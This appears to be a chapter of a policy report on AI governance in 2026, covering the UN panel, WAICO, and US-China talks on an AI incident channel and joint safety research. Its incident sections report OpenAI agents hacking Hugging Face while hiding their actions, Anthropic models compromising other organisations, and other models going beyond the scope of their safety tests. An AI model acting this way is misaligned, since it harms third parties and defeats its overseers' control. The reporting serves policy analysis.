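Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They argue that the brief sets aside a proven remedy, the ordinary law of corporate liability. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, similarly criticizes the preliminary report for defining AI without mentioning the people who build it.

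The critics have a point about the incident, since the panel itself said in its press release that the immediate lesson is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity. But a court can make a company pay for a break-in without anyone learning why its AI agents hid what they were doing. The panel is more worried that current training methods can produce such behaviour, a problem engineers would still have to solve if every company were careful about its networks.

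### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. About 1,500 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to China's National Business Daily (2026). They had four priorities:

- the opportunities and effects of AI
- help for countries that lack the means to develop or use it
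- safe and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Guterres told the delegates that any future agreement had to put safety first, especially the safety of children. According to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative governance system. Few governments would oppose this in principle, but it is hard to say what any of them should do differently as a result.

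When the UN asked governments and others before the meeting what mattered most to them, governments put practical help with AI first, while nearly every other group put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Among experts whom Brookings brought together later that month, several saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The experts also pointed out that the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

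### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed an international AI organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea later that year at a summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' meeting.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the ceremony (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, so it is not part of the UN, although its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims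 to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction", according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). States usually have to ratify such agreements after signing them, and neither Xinhua nor China Daily said when this one would take effect.

The 2026 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the next day. In a speech there, Xi promoted wider access to AI and presented China as the leader of a new global AI order, according to Reuters coverage that Brookings cites. Chinese officials offered to help other countries build their own AI and narrow what they called the intelligence gap. They contrasted this offer with an exclusive club. China's planning agency also published examples of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including security.

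The experts at the Brookings meeting noted that WAICO had no Western members, few African ones and few high-ranking signatories, and they thought it offered more show than clear commitments. They also thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing models that anyone can download than through diplomacy. Those releases pose a safety risk because, as the UN panel notes, developers can do almost nothing to stop people from misusing the models.

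### The argument for including every country

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025) sets out a mainly Chinese argument for a system centred on the United Nations. Yi Zeng, then China's representative on the panel that advises Bengio's safety report, led the work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge scholar. The contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Chinese state institutes, and a few from Europe and elsewhere. The paper argues that models and data cross borders so easily that no country can control the risks with its own laws or avoid them.

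They also argue that governance is fragmenting. Countries have different needs and abilities, and some use export controls to stay ahead, which makes others less willing to cooperate on safety. A universal system would give countries without advanced AI companies a say in the rules. The UN panel similarly warns that countries are passing conflicting AI laws, which makes it harder to compare tests or manage risks together.

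Zeng and colleagues cite a rise in recorded AI incidents, from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, as evidence of growing danger. These figures probably overstate the trend, because the database they used collects incidents from news reports, and journalists were writing far more about AI by 2024. But pooling reports is one of the better reasons for wide membership because, as the UN panel points out, no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Suppose a fault in a popular AI agent causes one accident a year in each of 12 countries. Each regulator would see only one accident on its own, but with a shared register they would all see 12 with the same cause.

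Legitimacy also matters because a government may have to ask its own companies and voters to accept limits on AI, and they will be harder to persuade if a few rich countries wrote those limits. A further reason, the UN panel suggests, is that countries that rely on foreign models may get access to AI but lose control over its standards and safeguards. Many of the governments in an American-led AI partnership want assurances that they will keep access to the best American models, after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

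### The American argument against global regulation

American officials have given two reasons for opposing a UN role. One came from Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, who called the scientific panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. Her objection is to the UN doing the work, so it would apply even if all the panel's findings were correct.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, made a broader argument at a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction. He also said a country does not need to own every part of its technology supply chain, only to be able to contribute to the next breakthrough,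 and that the best way to do so is through partnerships among free-market economies. By the end of the summit, Pax Silica had 24 signatories, and the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement on AI and economic growth.

Helberg makes a reasonable argument against heavy regulation, but the UN panel cannot regulate anything. American officials might answer that its reports will shape other countries' laws. Salvaggio, who wants more accountability for AI companies, also expects the panel's definitions to influence policy worldwide. Even so, the vote against the panel did little to protect American interests, because the panel went ahead and two Americans sit on it.

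The US government also has reason to suspect that a UN-centred system would favour China. The Group of 77 has 134 members, more than two thirds of the General Assembly, and negotiates jointly with China. In their report, Zeng and colleagues call for a UN-centred system and criticise export controls, which the United States uses heavily against China. Still, the Group of 77 doesn't simply follow China. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to it, and neither voted for the panel's members.

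### Slow meetings and crowded agendas

The UN has been slow on AI, as universal bodies are reputed to be. It took 21 months to get from the promise of a panel to a preliminary report, whereas Bengio's first safety report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit. Most of the 21 months went on negotiating the resolution and choosing the panel's members. The scientists wrote the UN report in three months, and their brief on OpenAI's agents within about two months of the incident.

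The gap between meetings is also long. The second Dialogue will meet ten months after the first. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.7 to 5.7 times as long between the two meetings. Delegates would need to revise any limit based on agents' capabilities at almost every meeting.

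Critics also fear that a forum for everyone will give safety less attention. This happened at the Dialogue, where safety was one of four priorities and governments cared more about another. That month the UN also launched a separate commission on AI with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, a worthwhile cause that doesn't need Anthropic's knowledge of dangerous models. The panel is an exception, since its scientists chose loss of control for their first brief, and critics complained that they had given it too much attention.

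Another worry is that a great power will use an open forum to gather supporters. Just Security observes that China presents itself as a champion of multilateralism in direct opposition to American export controls. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* describes AI as "geopolitical infrastructure" for China, similar to its Belt and Road foreign investment programme. WAICO gives this view some support, because China founded it as a separate body despite already having a seat in a UN process that it says should be central. China could reply that the UN is slow and that 29 willing countries can start sooner.

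The United States is also gathering supporters. Several experts at the Brookings meeting worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would divide the world into two camps. But Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

### Who has to be there

The best choice of members depends on the work. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13, according to the UN panel. Together, the two rivals produced 88% of the models, and they had about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. An agreement between them on how companies train frontier models could cover most of the activity, and adding another hundred countries would contribute little except legitimacy. A register of accidents or a defence against AI-enabled fraud would benefit more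 from wide membership, because the harm can occur anywhere.

Neither the UN nor WAICO has published any technical safety research or tests of its own. The UN panel comes closest, but it reviews evidence that others have gathered. It had to rely on OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR for the facts of its first brief, and it has no power to demand records from companies. WAICO's stated aims include safety, but the reports on its founding mention no laboratory, testing programme or budget.

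A forum with universal membership can still do technical work. Almost every country belonged to the World Health Organization when it set a standard for smallpox vaccine and had a Dutch laboratory test samples. Either forum would be well suited to similar work, such as testing AI safeguards in more languages. The network of testing institutes has tested them in ten. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the UN panel estimates that over 1,000 have enough written material and technical support for meaningful use in AI. Countries that build no frontier models have native speakers who could write prompts and judge answers. These countries could begin with downloadable Chinese models, which many of them are likely to use and which they could test without China's permission.

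One speaker at the Brookings meeting suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. The participants expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to an incident caused by a downloadable model.

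## Official talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have held official talks on AI since 2024, with little continuity between meetings. By early December 2026 they had agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and had held at least one session of a new AI dialogue. They had also promised to set up an incident channel, through which each government would warn the other of a serious AI incident.

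### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a senior diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. Both governments called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round.

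The two leaders made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war, but it is hard to verify because nuclear command systems are among the most secret things either country has. It is also narrow. If an AI system gave a president a false warning of incoming missiles and he had six minutes to respond, his government would keep the promise as long as he made the decision himself, even if he based it on the system's mistake.

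### What the private dialogues contributed

Scientists from the two countries were meeting more often than officials. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings between Chinese and mostly Western experts, began in England in October 2023. The convenors were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua University professors, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, participants agreed on red lines for AI, including systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval and systems that carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own. In Venice that September, they urged governments to create national authorities to detect AI incidents and coordinate responses.

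The Venice proposal resembles the incident channel that the two governments agreed on two years later, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the proposal influenced them. A government worried about hacking could easily think of an alert system itself, and others were proposing one too. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the UN Security Council for shared incident reporting (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Neither government credited the private dialogues in what it published about AI that month.

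The dialogues' influence on scientific work is easier to trace, because Bengio, Yao and Zhang also worked on the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. The dialogues have also produced a group of experts who know one another. The two governments could call on them if they ever want to discuss a technical question in the official talks, such as how to test whether a model would escape human control.

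### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). They also considered an official dialogue on AI but did not formally set one up.

Over the summer, several accidents gave the two governments more to discuss. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an incident the UN's scientific panel later examined. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Companies and testers also caught models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot going beyond the intended scope of safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). Because the accidents involved companies in both countries, each government had a reason to want warnings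 from the other.

On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent announced afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue, which might meet again in two months. The United States had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how the notification system would work.

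China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The qualification is needed because the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

Trump barely hinted at this diplomacy in public that week. On 24 September, a few hours before he met Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI, "exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Standing beside him later that day, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg concludes that Trump's public position and his government's private diplomacy did not fully match. The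 two were still compatible, because an alert system places no limits on what American companies may build.

### Two texts from Washington

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with three sentences on AI. China published its own list of results the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both passages, which are nearly identical:

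| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
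| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Officials must have negotiated this wording together, because two governments would hardly have written such similar sentences independently. That makes the differences more interesting.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does China's later account of the Shenzhen meeting. Either Xi agreed to something that his officials then ignored, or the White House overstated what he had said. The disagreement is mostly about pleasing Trump, but it could cause trouble in an emergency. Nobody has built a superintelligence as researchers define it, so an official who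 took the American text literally could conclude that the channel did not yet cover anything.

The difference in dates matters more. China committed to an exchange in November, while the American text also allowed an earlier one. Both sides wrote that they had agreed to establish the incident channel, so it did not yet exist. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the American text does not explain what would count as an incident, and the Chinese text does not either.

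Both governments described the dialogue's work as exchanging views, which is less than coordination and much less than joint research. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wanted to keep it that limited, writing that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

AI was also a small part of the visit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists it seventh of eight, between cooperation against illegal drugs and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they might stop disputes from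 escalating.

### Shenzhen and the missing round

On 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious plans for the dialogue. He expected it to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted it to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, and said Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance it.

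The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting at a tense time, three days after the United States had tightened its controls on AI chips. Three accounts of what they agreed about AI followed, and they don't match:

- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.
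- Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.
- China's official account has Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control".

Press reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" come from Trump's interview. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) names it as the source and adds that Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of super intelligence. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails. It attributes the remark about human control to Xi alone and doesn't describe it as an agreement. The White House publicised a different interview in *President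 Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), but that is not an agreed text either. So far, the evidence for agreed guardrails is Trump's own statement, and he said that nobody had defined them.

Bessent's account of the military understanding is more specific but still ambiguous. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A warship whose guns automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because no sailor could react in time, would break a rule about any military decision but probably not one about major actions. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" of the 2024 nuclear statement, since a person who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in every strike but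 may not control them. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is unclear whether the AI exchange due in November took place. Bessent, He and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video on 6 November. On 12 November, when reporters asked the Chinese commerce ministry about that call, its spokesman discussed trade and did not mention an AI session, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). As of 17 November, the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention an AI session or the incident channel.

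The two presidents covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and AI in an hour, so they can't have compared methods for testing models. The US government could still count their conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why a treasury secretary leads the talks

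Diplomats and national security officials ran the Geneva talks. In 2026, Bessent and He, who led their countries' trade negotiations, took over the AI talks, according to National Business Daily's report on the commerce ministry's briefing.

Using the trade teams for AI talks has advantages. By November, they had held eight rounds of talks since May 2025, whereas the Geneva delegations met once. Bessent and He know each other and can speak to their presidents directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), stressed that official approval matters a lot in China. Scientists and junior officials there can do much more once the leadership has signalled that the subject is permitted, as it clearly does by sending a vice-premier.

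The arrangement also ties AI safety to tariffs. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and Beijing cancels the next round of trade talks, the AI dialogue may stop too, even if nobody objects to it. Negotiators may also be tempted to bargain with safety. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and a Chinese negotiator could offer more openness about accidents in return for better chips. It would be unfortunate if either side came to see warnings about dangerous accidents as concessions, because they are worth giving even with nothing in return.

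Another difficulty is expertise. Bessent wants to discuss how to test models before their release, but the American government's testers work for the Commerce Department, not Bessent's Treasury Department. The Chinese experts who do comparable work are mostly at universities and state-backed institutes. Unless Bessent and He include such experts in the talks, the two sides can compare policies but not test results.

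Officials approved Hecker's 1994 visit to Chinese weapons scientists, but he went as a scientist. Bessent and He could similarly approve a list of subjects and let testers meet on their own. Such meetings might also continue during a dispute over tariffs, though Hecker's programme ended with the scandal of 1999.

### Calls that nobody answered

The incident channel has discouraging precedents. Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin had a direct telephone link from 1998. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. Jiang did not take a call from Clinton for a week. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China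 later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The equipment worked in both cases, so a better telephone would not have helped. One common explanation is that Chinese officials cannot speak for their government until its leaders have settled on a position, so an official who answers before then risks saying the wrong thing. Refusing a call is also a way to protest. In August 2022, China suspended several military exchanges and talks on climate change because the Speaker of the US House of Representatives had visited Taiwan.

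The United States and the Soviet Union designed their lines differently. Their 1963 hotline carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate and consult before replying. Under a 1987 agreement, they added nuclear risk reduction centres staffed day and night. The centres exchanged routine notices, such as those of planned missile launches, so the staff used the line regularly and did not have to learn how in a crisis. This resembles the "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues recommend for AI in the title of their article.

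An AI channel could follow the same model. A written alert would go to a duty officer, who could acknowledge it without speaking for China's leaders. Either side could send monthly practice alerts, which would quickly show if nobody was reading them. But no technical design prevents a government from ordering its duty officer not to reply in order to punish the other side.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism doesn't require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. The record supports his view on setting up a hotline, but using one seems to require a little more trust, or at least orders from superiors to answer calls even when relations are bad.

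### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is a good test of the proposed channel because nobody had ordered it. Lim and Kok say it involved 700 OpenAI agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend the company with closed American models but was blocked by their safeguards. The team turned to an openly available Chinese model.

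No channel existed at the time. Both known victims, OpenAI itself and Hugging Face, were based in the United States, but the agents could have reached a Chinese company just as easily. If they had broken into a large Chinese cloud provider, its security staff would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders coming from computers in the United States and covering their tracks. This would have looked very much like an American intelligence operation, and the Chinese government might have retaliated before anyone at OpenAI understood what had happened.

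### What counts as an incident

The two governments would first have to decide whether such an attack was worth an alert. Bessent and outside experts have described the channel's purpose in different ways, and the July attack falls within some of these descriptions but not all:

| Possible rule | Would the July attack have counted? |
|---|---|
| It could threaten national security | Doubtful, since the known victims were two companies |
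| It is serious and involves one of the sender's own models | Yes, since OpenAI is American |
| It crosses a border or might do so | Probably, since people all over the world use Hugging Face |

The first rule comes from the American proposal in New York. It would leave each government to decide what threatens the other's security, even though it may not know. The second is closest to what Bessent described in November, as reported by EconoTimes. Speakers at the Brookings event in October suggested something like the third.

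A broad reporting rule can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose American companies have 500 AI incidents a year, of which five could seriously harm China. Officials recognise four of the five and wrongly flag 4% of the rest, or about 20. Beijing would receive 24 alerts, and only one in six would matter. A minister who received every alert would soon stop reading them. Instead, technicians could exchange routine notices, while urgent alerts would reach senior officials at any hour. Sun also recommends an agreed classification of incidents, named contacts and emergency procedures.

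The rule should also cover incidents that a government can't yet explain. In the first hours of the July attack, Hugging Face and the US government might not have known whose agents were responsible. A rule limited to the sender's own models would have kept the Americans silent until somebody traced the agents to OpenAI.

### Who answers, and how fast

The company whose model misbehaved or the victim usually notices an AI accident before any government does. Sometimes neither notices at the time, as when Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only later. Lim and Kok identify the lack of private-sector involvement as a key gap in the plan. In July, OpenAI would have had to tell an American official, who would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. A company afraid of lawsuits and regulators has good reasons to investigate an accident for a few more days before reporting it. The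 channel can therefore work no faster than each country's rules for reporting accidents to its government allow.

EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel. The Treasury is poorly suited to the job, because whoever answers needs to understand a technical report and be able to reach the companies that should act on it. Each country probably needs a cybersecurity or AI testing agency to answer, with Bessent and He available to handle disputes.

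Staff would also have to work nights, because in July 3 p.m. on a Friday in Washington is 3 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. If a message waits eight hours for an office to open, 700 agents each trying one password a minute will make 336,000 attempts in that time. A realistic standard might be an acknowledgement within an hour, a first account of the facts within a day and a fuller report a few weeks later. The first message would often be partly wrong, so both sides would need to accept corrections without treating them as proof of lying.

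### What to disclose, and what happens next

A useful alert has to contain enough information for the other side to defend itself. In the imagined attack on the Chinese provider, this would include when the attack began, which internet addresses the agents used, which machines they had entered and whether OpenAI had stopped them. The United States could reasonably withhold the model itself and how the agents got around OpenAI's network restrictions, since that method could help somebody attack other companies. But if the agents had used a fault in software that Chinese companies also ran, China would need to know about the fault to repair it, though American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep it secret for their own use.

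The contents of the alert also affect whether the recipient believes it. Suppose Chinese analysts think the attack is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. An honest government would send a message calling it an accident nine times out of ten, but a hostile one might send the same message half the time, as cover. After receiving it, the analysts should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

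Suppose the message also lists every machine the agents entered and every password they stole. A hostile government would rarely reveal this, because China could then lock it out. If a hostile government would send the list 5% of the time and an honest one 60% of the time, the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.6), or about 8%. A detailed list is therefore much more reassuring than a short apology, but a government in a hurry is likely to send the apology first.

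Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which the two sides exchange limited information about incidents, including what is already public, before they negotiate what each must disclose. The July attack would suit this well because Hugging Face has published a technical timeline of the intrusion. American and Chinese officials could use the timeline to rehearse an exchange without revealing any secrets. One side would draft the alert it would have sent, and the other would list what else it would have needed to know.

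Both governments would also have to decide what each must do after an alert. At a minimum, the sender should report when it has stopped the agents, and the recipient should confirm whether it found any damage. It would help if both agreed in advance that an alert is not an admission of legal liability and that the recipient will not impose sanctions because of it. Otherwise, a government that expects to be punished for sending an alert will keep quiet and hope nobody traces the attack. Such a promise would be hard to keep if an accident had shut down a hospital, and neither side has publicly offered one.

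The channel would probably have made little difference to the real attack in July. Hugging Face needed capable tools that would help it defend itself, and it got them from a Chinese model that anyone can download. A confidential warning might have been more useful to Moonshot, whose model later went beyond the limits of a test, because the company could have checked the model's restrictions sooner. But an American official who explained in detail how OpenAI's agents had escaped would also have told a competitor what those agents could do.

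## Which AI safety problems rivals can work on together

A rival can learn too much from an incident alert and far more from joint research, though how much depends on the subject. Two countries can agree on how to write up a test without learning anything about each other's models, but they can't jointly test whether those models could help with weapons without revealing something about them. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival and assess four areas of technical AI safety against them.

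### Four risks of working with a rival

The first risk is that joint safety work makes AI more capable everywhere, a side effect researchers call a capability externality. This can happen because a method that makes a model safer also makes it better at its job, or because companies can release a model sooner once it is safer. A state that wanted the gain for itself would object to sharing it, while one that thought the new capability dangerous in anyone's hands might not want even its own scientists to do the research.

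The second risk is that the rival gains more than the leading country. Suppose the leading country's best model scores 80 on a test and its rival's scores 60. A joint project adds 15 points to the rival's score but only 5 to the leader's, because the leader already knew most of the findings. The best score in the world rises from 80 to 85, which is the first risk, and the gap narrows from 20 points to 10, which is the second. The leading country may be willing to take the first risk but not the second.

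The other two risks don't depend on AI getting better. Joint work can expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers want to protect from AI-driven attacks. It can also let a rival do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software both sides will use, or by misusing computers that one side has lent to the project.

Governments already have rules for research with foreign partners. An academic may have to check a partner's employer against sanctions lists, ask whether it has military links and find out whether export controls cover the work. These checks do little to help the academic decide whether a method for monitoring chips is safer to share than a method for testing models.

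### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues rate the areas as follows:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Verification methods | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |
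| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |

Shared protocols are best suited to cooperation between rivals. These are written procedures or standards, such as what a company's safety framework should contain or what counts as an AI incident. Experts who write them are mostly organizing what all sides already know, so they teach a rival little, and they don't need access to anyone's models. Even standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could be suitable, since countries have agreed on encryption standards while keeping their own systems private. In 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and experts could compare these with the commitments from Seoul.

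The main danger with protocols is that states and companies use standards bodies to favour their own products. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese bodies have used this to justify imposing international standards on foreign companies in China when Chinese participants had largely pushed those standards through. They consider such misuse the exception.

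Research on verification, which means checking that another party is doing what it said it would do, comes second. A verifier starts with the model, the data and the developer's claim to have trained the model on that data, and only has to confirm or refute the claim, whereas a tester who tries to find out what data went into a model may discover something new. The two sides choose in advance which claims to check, so they can pick ones that reveal nothing about how to build a better model. For example, they could work on a method for showing how much computing power a training run used.

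Verification is riskier in the other two columns. Inspectors who count chips may also notice how a site is guarded, and a rival that helps design the equipment could build in a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders who find faults. Joint development also makes each side more likely to trust a method, because its own scientists have tried it out, as in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988.

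Evaluations are risky because the techniques testers use to find out the most a model can do also improve the product. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the phrase into the standing instructions of some models. A team that wants a model to have a dangerous ability can also use test scores to track its progress. These problems hardly arise in tests of whether a model repeats falsehoods or works as well in Swahili as in English.

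Infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research) gets the worst ratings because it is useful for almost anything. Scientists could use a jointly owned computing cluster to study how models deceive people, or to train a more capable model. But sharing a cluster lets each side see what the other runs on it, which makes a secret advance less likely. Simple testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, carries much less risk.

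Bucknall and colleagues based the ratings on judgement rather than measurement, and they rated only the risks, leaving the benefits of each area to later research. Protocols score well partly because they contain little that is new. A government that always chose the safest subject could end up with an agreement that changed nothing.

### A report form and a weapons test

Suppose American and Chinese testers want to agree on a standard form for reporting test results. The form might ask for:

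- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompts, the tools the model could use and any limit on the length of its answers
- the number of attempts at each task
- how the testers marked the answers, and how uncertain the score is

Three friendly institutes once had to share their code to find out why their maths scores for the same model differed by more than six points. A form like this would have pointed to the cause much sooner. The two sides can agree on the form without revealing any scores, and using it doesn't improve any model. A hostile official could do little to sabotage it beyond arguing for questions that make their own country's models look good.

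Suppose the same testers want to find out together whether each country's best model could help somebody make a biological weapon. They need hard questions with correct answers, and those answers may themselves be dangerous. The choice of questions would also show what each government's experts know and what they fear most. To find each model's limits, the testers would have to share their best methods of drawing out its abilities. Each side might also have to give the other privileged access to an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off, and the other side could use that access to copy the model or tamper with it.

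The results could help a weapons programme too. A test might have 100 questions, 20 on each of five stages of the work. A total score of 76 would be of little use to anyone planning an attack. But if the model got 19 right in each of four stages and none in the fifth, the scores for each stage would show a hostile programme which one the model needed more training on. Bucknall and colleagues give evaluations no risk rating above moderate, which is probably too low for this kind of test.

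As a compromise, each country could test its own models with its own questions and report the results on the shared form. This would avoid exchanging dangerous information, but the rival would have to trust the report. Engineers have built early versions of secure computing environments that let testers run questions on a model without disclosing them. These could eventually allow a real joint test, but both governments would first need to be sure that nothing could leak from the environment and that it contained the right model.

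### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement begin with computer chips, because data and ideas are much easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, although a few are enough to run it. Only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

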